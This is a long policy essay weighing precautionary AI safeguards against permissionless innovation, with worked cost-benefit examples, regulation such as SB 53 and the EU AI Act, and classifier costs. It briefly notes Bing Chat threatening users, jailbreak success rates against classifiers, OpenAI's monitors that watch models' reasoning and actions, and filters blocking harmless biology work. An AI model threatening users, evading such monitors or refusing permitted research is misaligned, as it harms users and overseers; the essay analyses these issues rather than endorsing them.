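Suppose the harm would cost $10 billion, and a safeguard costing $20 million would prevent half of it on average. If p, the probability of the harm without the safeguard, is 1%, the safeguard prevents an expected $50 million of harm and is worth its cost. If p is 0.1%, it prevents an expected $5 million, which is less than it costs. The expected benefit equals the cost when p is 0.4%.

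A sensible person could put the chance of harm at either 1% or 0.1%, and nobody can settle which is right by counting past cases. An observer would need to see about 750 independent periods without harm to be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below 0.4% in each period. A shorter record without harm is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. A vehicle with a 10% chance of disaster on every flight would complete nine flights safely about 39% of the time.

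Laboratory trials don't measure p either, only one of the things it depends on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts for a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site study with a much more alarming result, in which AI made beginners five times as successful. Forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak caused by people.

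In the example, doubling p changes the decision only if p started between 0.2% and 0.4%. Someone who started at 0.1% would still reject the safeguard, and someone who started at 1% already wanted it. The forecasters' estimates of the risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. They may have learned something, but they could also have agreed on a wrong estimate.

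Uncertainty about p is not in itself a reason to use the lower figure. If somebody thinks 1% and 0.1% are equally likely, the average is 0.55%, and the $20 million safeguard prevents an expected $27.5 million of harm. The safeguard is worth its cost as long as the chance that p is 1% is more than one in three, so the higher figure doesn't have to be the more likely one.

The problem with this reasoning is that it can justify a safeguard against any disaster someone imagines to be big enough. If H is $200 billion, which is on the scale OpenAI calls severe, the same safeguard is worth its cost at a p of just 0.02%, and hardly anyone could prove that the chance is lower than that. A critic can respond that the estimate of r is too high. If an attacker could switch to an unprotected open-weight model a few months later, the safeguard might prevent only 5% of the harm instead of half. For a $10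 billion harm, p would then have to be above 4% to justify the safeguard.

Developers can learn more about r than about p, because they can pay people to attack their safeguards and check which other models would give an attacker the same help. They can also measure much of C. But the decision still depends on p, which they have to estimate by judgement.

### How much proof should come first?

The same difficulty arises in the political debate over "evidence-based AI policy". In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Several members of Congress objected that little scientific evidence showed advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science.

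*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) answers this line of argument, and begins by quoting several versions of it. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. He thought discussion of this risk was still mostly hypothetical. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from very advanced AI, since no past data exist to check the estimates against. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took a milder position. They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, and also called for more research and monitoring.

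It makes sense to ask about marginal risk because, without a comparison, people may blame AI for things that anyone could already do with a search engine. In the Active Site trial, more people in the internet group than in the AI group completed the central tasks. A researcher who had tested only the AI group would have seen four beginners carry out the key steps for making a virus, and might have concluded that AI had given them a dangerous ability.

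If safeguards have to wait for proof of marginal risk, though, they may never come in time. A trial of 153 people would usually miss a doubling of the odds, so it could easily fail to demonstrate an effect even if AI gave attackers considerable help. By the time a larger trial had found the effect, developers would have replaced the models it studied, so a policymaker who insisted on proof, even in good faith, could be a year behind.

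Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to study than others, and there is no data at all on harms without precedent. Much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from academics those companies have funded.

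They compare the debate with earlier ones over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more research to delay regulation. They print similar-sounding statements from the three debates side by side and invite the reader to guess which debate each came from. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

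These precedents show that a powerful industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but they are less helpful for judging whether the demand is wrong in this case. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing evidence that existed. The largest laboratory trial on AI and biological weapons found at most a modest effect. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. A fair count would include warnings of harms that did not occur, such as OpenAI's fear in 2019 that GPT-2 would fill the internet with fake news.

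Another difference is that tobacco companies denied their products were dangerous, while several leading AI developers have publicly warned about the dangers of theirs. But outsiders depended on tobacco companies for much of what they knew about the companies' research, just as they depend on AI developers for most test results on unreleased models.

Casper and colleagues also object that five of the seventeen people behind the milder proposal had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't show whether the proposal is right. The objection also makes little difference to the safeguards developers have adopted so far, because Bommasani and his co-authors set their high standard for policies that commit a government heavily. A filter that a company applies to its own product and can quickly remove is a small commitment, as long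 as the company is willing to remove it.

### Gathering evidence first, or acting meanwhile

In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts concerns process. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

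Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures of this kind. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, monitor use after release and report serious incidents. Other measures would protect employees who report violations and let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. When Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions in February 2025, they found large gaps in all of them. The United States had fully adopted only one of the fifteen, a government institute for AI safety.

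This argument supports some of the developers' precautions better than others. Monitoring and incident reporting produce evidence about misuse, so a lack of evidence is a reason to start them. A classifier that blocks requests is closer to a substantive rule. It stops some legitimate work, and the developer learns little about what the blocked requests would have led to.

California took a similar middle course. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had also co-written the proposal that Casper and colleagues criticised. The group recommended greater transparency, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It also thought that evidence should include forecasts, simulations and historical experience as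 well as observed harm. It pointed out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon go off to predict that one would do enormous damage.

That comparison is of limited help with AI, because physicists can calculate a bomb's effect from well-tested laws, but there is no comparable theory for predicting from a model's test scores how many people will use it to build a weapon. But the group's recommendations don't depend on such a theory, since most would be useful whether the danger turned out to be large or small. California turned part of the advice into law in September 2025 with SB 53, which, as Anthropic notes, requires frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

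A developer can also impose the safeguard at once and collect the evidence while it is running. The earlier example shows when this is better than waiting. Suppose that p is either 1% or 0.1%, and that a $2 million trial will reveal which halfway through the period in which the safeguard matters. Assume that costs and benefits build up evenly over time. The table gives the average net benefit, in millions of dollars, as estimated by someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that p is 1% and by someone who thinks the chance is 20%.

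| Choice | 50% chance that p is 1% | 20% chance that p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, run no trial | 7.5 | −6 |
| Wait for the trial, then act only if p is 1% | 5.5 | 1 |
| Act now, remove the safeguard if p is 0.1% | 9.25 | −2 |
| Act now, run the trial, but never remove the safeguard | 5.5 | −8 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 |

Both people should pay for the trial, but the more worried one should impose the safeguard while it runs, and the less worried one should wait for the results. The trial is worth paying for only because it can change the decision, so a developer that will keep the safeguard whatever the results wastes the $2 million.

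The example assumes that trial results arrive sooner than they did for Opus 4, where they came nine months after the release, when Anthropic already had a stronger model. If the results arrive only at the end of the period, the person who waits for them gets no benefit from the safeguard and still pays for the trial. The results can then help only with later models, and only if the developer can judge how much those models differ from the ones in the trial.

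The size of the potential harm and whether anyone can undo it matter as well as its probability. Delaying a safeguard is easier to defend for a hosted model than for published weights, which nobody can recall. In both cases, the developer cannot infer from a shortage of evidence which column of the table it is in.

A developer can decide beforehand which results would change its mind. The METR essay recommends thinking in advance about which findings should trigger a safeguard, and a developer can do the same for findings that should end one. Before a trial begins, it could announce that it will relax a filter if the upper end of the estimated uplift is below some figure. If Anthropic had published such a figure for Opus 4, outsiders could at least have asked whether a range of 0.74 to 2.62 was low enough.

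## What do advocates of permissionless innovation object?

A calculation of expected benefit does not settle who must supply the estimates, or who should give way if nobody can. Advocates of permissionless innovation think whoever wants a restriction should have to supply them, and should give way if they can't be supplied. They would rather deal with problems as they appear.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst now at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, turned this attitude into a general doctrine. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, starts from what he calls the permission question, which is whether the creators of a new technology must get officials' approval before developing and releasing it. Under the precautionary principle, as he describes it, they must wait until they can prove that it will cause no harm. He wants policymakers to impose no preventive restrictions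 without "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm".

Thierer's main example is the internet. A 1982 handbook at MIT warned students that sending email for profit over ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, was antisocial and illegal. Thierer accepts that the people behind such rules meant well, but thinks they could not imagine what an open network would produce. After the network opened to business in the early 1990s, online shops, search engines and blogs followed. Nobody could have measured what was lost while the ban lasted, because the businesses it prevented did not exist.

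In the 2016 edition of the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer accepts at least a light form of precaution where a new technology threatens tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm. He notes that governments restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas. He prefers to call this the "anti-catastrophe principle", to keep the exception narrow.

### Anticipation and resilience

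Thierer owes much of his argument to the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, Wildavsky wrote a letter to *American Scientist* explaining why it had not changed his mind about risk. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) contrasts anticipation, which prevents harm before it occurs, with resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties afterwards. Wildavsky argues that if people need a guarantee against error before they try anything, they cannot try anything new. They also lose the errors that would have shown them how to make a technology safer, since early models are rarely reliable and later ones improve on them.

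Wildavsky also worried that, because possible harms vastly outnumber those that have happened, a society that tried to guard against all of them would have few resources left to deal with one it missed. The expense also drives out small organisations, and the large ones that remain tend to respond to trouble slowly and in the same way. Wildavsky preferred variety, so although he did not want to ban nuclear power, he said he would want to limit it if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry.

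Wildavsky saw the choice as a matter of balance and wanted to anticipate only the most likely or most dangerous evils. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if people think the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe, they would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky still agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, although he thought resilience was usually better.

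In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023), a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and lists it among the enemies of progress. He writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he describes deaths that AI could have prevented as "a form of murder".

In 2025 and 2026, the advocates turned to frontier AI. Thierer told a House subcommittee that American developers could be squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state and local rules. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill as a plan for comprehensive government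 control over AI and advanced computing. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), Pethokoukis attributes calls for such a ban to an aversion to the risk and disruption of economic dynamism.

All these writings are aimed at governments, but their arguments are also relevant to developers, because a company can make the same mistakes about risk as a regulator.

### Who has to prove what?

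A developer that applies safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger has accepted the burden of proving safety. Thierer would instead require those who want safeguards to prove the danger. Wildavsky thought the burden of proving safety was ruinous, because anyone who tries to prove that no harm will occur has to eliminate one hypothetical danger after another, at great expense. Anthropic tried for a long time to rule out danger from Claude Opus 4 and could not, which supports his view.

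The best reply is that a burden of proof only matters when the evidence is inconclusive, and where to put it depends on which mistake would be worse. Criminal courts favour the accused because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Drug regulators instead require a drug's maker to show that it is safe. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up the sedative thalidomide because its maker had not done so, although she did not yet know that it caused birth defects. In countries that had allowed the drug, thousands of children were born with severe birth defects. The economist John Quiggin (2023), replying to Andreessen, thinks precaution is right for new medicines but not for new restaurant menus.

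The burden of proof should also depend on who can get the evidence. Before a release, only the developer and the testers it invites can examine the model. If critics had to prove that an unreleased model was dangerous, they would almost always fail, whatever the model could do.

For severe harms, then, the developer should carry the burden of showing that a model is safe enough. But that burden should be possible to meet. If no test result would ever satisfy the developer, Wildavsky's complaint is justified.

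### Harms that nobody foresees

Wildavsky doubted that anyone could know in advance which precautions would work. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies his book to California's vetoed SB 1047. In the passages it quotes, Wildavsky writes that society has to search for safety, and that people often learn only afterwards whether an act made them safer. He adds that the same objects bring both safety and danger, so people cannot remove old risks without taking on new ones.

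AI developers' record gives this objection some support. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 did not come true, and the contractors who got into Anthropic's models did not need to steal the weights that the company had focused on protecting. Safety and danger are also entangled in cybersecurity, where a filter that stops an attacker from writing an exploit can stop a defender from checking whether a fix works.

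Wildavsky's third principle, the "rule of sacrifice", is that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks, because a system whose parts never face danger cannot adapt to new dangers. AEI concludes that open-source AI must be central to safety, because it lets many people experiment and learn from one another's failures.

The main reply is that trial and error works only if people survive the error and can correct it. Suppose a gamble pays well on average but carries a 1% chance of ruin each time. Of the people who take it a hundred times, about 63% will be ruined and unable to use what they learned. The rule of sacrifice has the same limit. Competitors can learn from a company's failure because the failure doesn't spread to them.

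Three Mile Island is a good example of an error an industry could learn from. Part of the reactor core melted, but the building around it held most of the radioactive material. Engineers had built it to contain an accident that no commercial American plant had yet suffered. The Chernobyl reactor, which failed seven years later, had no comparable structure. The resilience that Wildavsky admired depended in this case on earlier anticipation.

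To correct an error, people also have to notice it, trace it to its cause and stop it before the damage becomes too great. AI risks differ a lot in these respects:

| Harm | Can society absorb the first case? | Can anyone correct the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery or bad advice from a hosted model | Yes, though some users may suffer badly | Yes, the developer can replace the model |
| Hacking with a hosted model | Usually, unless many essential systems fail at once | Mostly, by closing accounts and repairing software |
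| Hacking with an open-weight model | Usually, with the same exception | Partly, since software makers can repair flaws but nobody can recall the model |
| A pandemic from an engineered pathogen | Perhaps not, since it could kill millions | Hardly, since nobody can recall the pathogen and vaccines take months |

Trial and error is therefore a sound approach to most AI faults, including many that people find alarming, but a poor one to engineered pandemics, the danger for which Anthropic and OpenAI built their first strong safeguards. Hacking falls between the two. Defenders can learn from a single intrusion, but an attack that disabled hospitals, banks and power grids at once might do its damage before anyone could apply what they had learned.

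Even in biology, developers can learn from errors if they first make the errors harmless. The Active Site laboratory trial used a harmless virus, and Anthropic pays hackers to break its classifiers before a criminal does. Developers can also block detailed help with making any pathogen without knowing which one an attacker would choose. But Wildavsky's doubts apply more strongly the more a safeguard depends on predicting exactly what an attacker will do.

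### The harm done by delay

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known criticism of precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If a principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids every course, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. People miss the contradiction because they notice some dangers and overlook others. For instance, they fear a new drug but forget the patients who will die without it.

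Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 fits his description. If the company had released the model to everyone, criminals could have used it to exploit flaws in software. By restricting it, the company left most defenders without a tool that could have helped them repair those flaws. A strict rule against risking serious harm would have forbidden both choices and given Anthropic no way to compare them.

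Thierer adds that the victims of delay are hard to see. He draws on Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist, who complained that people judge a policy by its visible effects and ignore its less visible ones. Newspapers can name the victims of a harmful drug that a regulator approved, but nobody can tell which of the patients who died while a useful drug was delayed would have been saved by it.

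An estimate cited in Andreessen's manifesto could strengthen this objection. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. If that held for AI, everyone else would lose $49 million for every $1 million a developer gave up through a delay, so a company that counted only its own losses would be much too willing to wait.

But the company would not bear most of the harm from a disaster either. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however many people die. This makes a developer too reckless, and there is no reason to expect it to cancel out the first bias, which makes a developer too cautious.

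Sunstein still saw a place for precaution, but he wanted people to compare the risks on both sides. For the worst dangers, he proposed an anti-catastrophe principle that applies when nobody can estimate their probability. Developers rarely follow the strict rule he criticised. OpenAI delayed Astra by weeks and then released it with safeguards, so most of the benefits came only a little later. The safeguards' drawbacks after release are a separate matter, and people can at least partly measure them.

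Moving faster can also delay a technology if it leads to an accident. After Three Mile Island, American regulators approved no new reactor construction until 2012. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for the failure to build more nuclear plants, and weak demand and rising costs had already reduced orders before the accident, but the accident made the technology harder to defend. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, summarises the equivalent argument for AI as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Someone who wants the benefits of AI as soon as possible can therefore favour some safeguards, if they make a disaster and a political backlash less likely.

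### Catastrophes big enough to justify anything

If a developer multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm, almost any safeguard can look worthwhile. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a forecast more than ten years ahead that depends on several assumptions is a guess about something unknowable. It also complains that many people who called for a global pause in training did not mention the downsides.

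Wildavsky argued that people who assess a risk already weigh each outcome by how bad it would be. If they then decide to "be conservative" and lean further towards safety, they count the same fear twice, and in his view they are merely protecting the policy they wanted from the start.

Cautious estimates can also compound. Suppose an attacker must get through five stages to make and release a weapon, and an analyst's best estimate is a 10% chance of success at each, given success at the one before. The chance of getting through all five is 1 in 100,000. A more cautious analyst who uses 30% at each stage gets about 1 in 400. Each 30% figure looks reasonable on its own, but together they make the final estimate 243 times as high. Developers risk this error when they assume a skilled attacker, a model without refusals and a low warning threshold all at once. They may have a good reason for each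 assumption, but they should also work out the combined effect.

However, the objection also applies to imagined benefits. If AI might cure most diseases, even a small chance of getting those cures sooner could justify almost any risk. Andreessen reasons in much this way when he treats every delay as causing deaths without asking whether faster development might cause deaths too.

Developers have not used imagined catastrophes to restrict everything. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after testing it, and Anthropic left Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections. Testing that regularly clears models can't justify every restriction. This defense is harder to make for the Sanders-Casar bill, since nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

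Thierer's exception requires a harm to be tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and a table on the same page of the 2016 edition adds "highly probable". A pandemic caused with the help of AI would meet most of these conditions, but hardly anyone thinks that one particular model is highly likely to cause it. Requiring high probability would also rule out restrictions on uranium, Thierer's own example, because very few potential buyers would build a bomb. The example makes sense only if a severe enough harm can justify a precaution at a fairly low probability.

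### Incumbents and their rivals

Advocates of permissionless innovation also suspect that established companies benefit from fear of new technologies. In the 2016 Mercatus Center edition, Thierer accused these companies of exploiting that fear to protect older products. Wildavsky expected expensive precautions to weaken small competitors. Andreessen's list of enemies includes regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

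Matthew Petti applied the charge to frontier AI in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in September 2026. He argued that would-be regulators, including the industry's own leaders, want to keep the technology in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". He said a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public unable to understand the state of AI or to defend itself against harmful uses.

Leading developers have asked for rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. In September, Amodei urged the top companies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining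 in its own development.

The suspicion has the most grounds in the case of open-weight models, because they compete with hosted ones. In July, Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. Masnick (2026) reported on the technology site Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed after some hesitation, leaving Anthropic as the only major company that had not. Anthropic has never published the weights of a model. It said that it did not want a ban, but Masnick thought it wanted to prohibit everything that makes open models good.

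In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that the companies' warnings are sincere. Their leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

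This is a good answer to the charge that there is a plot, but a rule proposed sincerely can still keep out rivals. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they could sell more. Whatever the motives behind it, a rule that costs every developer $5 million a year takes 1% of annual revenue from a company with $500 million and 25% from one with $20 million.

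Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small companies, although a small company can also train or modify a dangerous model. The loss of scrutiny is harder to repair, because outsiders can study a restricted model only if its developer lets them, whereas anyone can examine an open-weight model, as the TamperBench team did. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". If evaluators could also publish their findings without the company's approval, that would answer a good part of Petti's complaint, because the public would not have to rely only on what the company chose to release.

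Petti's objection is much weaker against a company that restricts only its own product than against precautions that everyone must take. When Anthropic puts a biology filter on Claude, it doesn't stop anyone else from building or studying a model.

### When private caution becomes a general rule

Thierer's doctrine concerns permission from the state, which both sides often miss. He says explicitly that he is criticising precautions that officials mandate and enforce, and that the same steps may be far wiser when families, businesses or other organisations take them for themselves. A company that decides to hold back its own model has not asked an official for permission, and the doctrine does not forbid that decision.

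His followers sometimes go further and recommend such restraint. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, urges AI leaders to look for solutions themselves before turning to politicians. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, say Thierer and similar writers on AI want the government to enforce existing laws and support self-regulation with "soft law", meaning standards, guidelines and other tools that aren't legally binding. The safety frameworks of 2023 to 2025 were close to this approach.

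Thierer also warned in 2014 against turning every sensible industry practice into a legal duty. California's SB 53 did this to a limited extent. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they don't, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

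Under SB 53, a company still writes its own framework, chooses its safeguards and releases its models without anyone's approval. It can change its promises as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. The law therefore requires caution that was previously voluntary, but doesn't create a system of permission. Awkwardly, it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking their promises.

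The European Union went further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm across society. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Under its safety chapter, developers set risk levels in advance, give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Much of this resembles what the leading companies were already doing voluntarily.

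Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. From August 2026 the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Developers don't need a licence before release, so this is not quite the "Mother, may I" system that Thierer fears. But officials can overrule a developer's private decision about which risks are acceptable.

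A law on this scale can affect people outside its territory. If building one version of a model for the whole world is cheaper, a user in Texas may get a product designed to meet EU rules. *Radical Optionality* also notes the opposite danger, that overly strict rules could drive development to places with less oversight.

When a few companies dominate the market, their voluntary safeguards can become general restrictions without any law. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked by one company can try another, but may have no alternative if every leading company uses a similar filter. Open-weight models are still an option, though they are a few months behind the frontier, so restricting them would make the filters on hosted models much more like public rules.

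An agreement among the leading companies to limit the pace of AI development would have a similar effect. It could be both the voluntary self-regulation that Thierer favours and a cartel, which Andreessen counts among his enemies. To an outsider, whether a legislature or a group of competitors made the rule matters less than whether anyone remains free to do otherwise.

### Resilience in place of restraint

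Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position between Thierer's and the developers'. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society through people and institutions. They reject the view of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

Advocates of permissionless innovation would place most defences against misuse outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether the person is selling shoes or stealing passwords. An email provider has a better chance of detecting the theft because it can see the sender, the links and thousands of similar messages. Advocates also argue that letting only a few organisations control AI makes society more fragile, because a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who depends on it.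 Wildavsky made much the same argument about large organisations.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, while announcing a new research organisation. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want many kinds of defence, not just making the model itself behave well, and say that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to treating the preservation of existing arrangements as a goal in itself.

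This advice is hard to fault if others will soon have similar models. A filter on Claude does not stop an attacker who uses an open-weight model instead. Faster software repairs help against attackers whichever model they use, and against those who use no AI. Better detection of outbreaks would be worth having even if no one ever used AI to make a pathogen, so the case for it does not depend on estimating how likely that is.

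Much of this is anticipation in Wildavsky's sense, because people have to build the defences before the attack. These defences often take longer to build than a classifier does. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that governments will find it harder to improvise a response to future AI risks than to those of Mythos Preview. A developer also can't build most of society's defences itself. It can't make hospitals update their computers or require every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

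A developer can restrict its own model while others prepare, and help them prepare faster. Anthropic did both in Project Glasswing, though the restriction was useful only to the extent that its partners repaired important software before attackers had a comparable model.

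## What do safeguards imposed in advance cost, and who pays?

When a developer restricts a model while others prepare their defences, it immediately has to pay for computing and staff time, and it loses sales. Some of its customers also get a refusal or a weaker answer to a harmless question. When a filter targets a rare kind of misuse, these customers make up nearly everyone it blocks.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

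A false positive is a harmless request that a filter blocks by mistake. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a model, and one in a million is a real attempt to get help with a biological weapon. The filter catches 95% of the attempts and blocks 0.05% of the harmless conversations, about the rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports for real traffic. It would then stop nine or ten of the 10 attempts and block about 5,000 harmless conversations, so about 99.8% of the conversations it blocked would be harmless.

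The share of blocked conversations that are malicious depends mostly on the base rate, which is how common misuse is, and less on the filter's accuracy. If the filter caught every attempt, the share would hardly move. If it wrongly blocked a tenth as many harmless conversations, it would still block about 50 of them for each malicious one. At one attempt in 10,000 conversations, the original filter would stop 950 attempts, and about 16% of the blocked conversations would be malicious.

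Nobody knows the base rate, but few cases are publicly known. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases from Anthropic's September threat report in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic may have missed other cases or chosen not to publish them.

A filter with this many false positives can still be worth having. If each mistaken block wastes $5 of someone's time, the 5,000 blocks cost $25,000, or about $2,600 for each attempt stopped. Even if only one attempt in 10,000 would have ended in an attack, the filter costs about $26 million per attack prevented, which is little compared with billions of dollars in harm.

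The filter's mistakes fall mostly on a few people. If biology makes up 1% of all conversations and every mistake happens there, an overall error rate of 0.05% means an error rate of 5% in biology. A biologist who has 20 such conversations a week would lose about one a week to the filter, while a lawyer using the same model would lose none.

### The computing bill

Anthropic's first classifiers refused far too many requests to be usable. According to the original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai because its designers had prioritized resistance to attack. The revised version, from January 2025, refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and needed 23.7% more computing. At that rate, a company that spends $5 billion a year running its models would pay almost $1.2 billion more.

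In return, the classifiers cut the success rate of artificially generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models. The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. That version also covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the same methods to a wider range of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

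Later designs save computation by running the stronger check on only some conversations. In one, a small classifier screens everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a stronger one that uses three times as much computation. If the small one uses 1 unit per conversation, the pair averages 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.3 units, compared with 3 for running the stronger one on everything. The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so the first check adds almost no computation.

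The two-stage system, which runs the strong classifier only on conversations flagged by a lighter screen, takes about 3.5% as much computing as the classifiers of January 2025. Because that figure is relative to the old classifiers, the system adds much less than 3.5% to the computing needed to run the model. *Exstill* gives Anthropic's estimate as roughly 1% of computing on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The drawback is that the strong classifier never checks conversations that the first screen lets through.

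OpenAI's monitoring is much more expensive because it is meant to detect harmful actions that models take on their own, during training and testing as well as in use. Simple detectors check every piece of text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its full sequence of actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the activity.

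In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run a model to produce answers or actions. The share varied widely by type of work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which overstates it unless the whole cluster is doing monitored work. If monitored work takes up 30% of a company's computing, the monitors add 6% to the company's total.

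An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of the safeguards directly to customers, eWeek reports. Customers may still be affected indirectly, because OpenAI can't also use the computers running the safeguards to serve them or to develop better models.

The wider security effort also delayed OpenAI's work. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, along with many research jobs that staff had not yet moved to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Because the Hugging Face break-in prompted part of this work, only some of the cost and delay came from acting before harm.

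### Harmless work that gets blocked

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they intervened on most requests from biologists and chemists.

Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the filter because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy researchers need this ability because they use such viruses to deliver treatments, but someone trying to design a dangerous virus could also use it.

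Medical research often overlaps with dangerous biology. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks dangerous-looking biology will therefore block some medical research, even if its designers understand the subject well.

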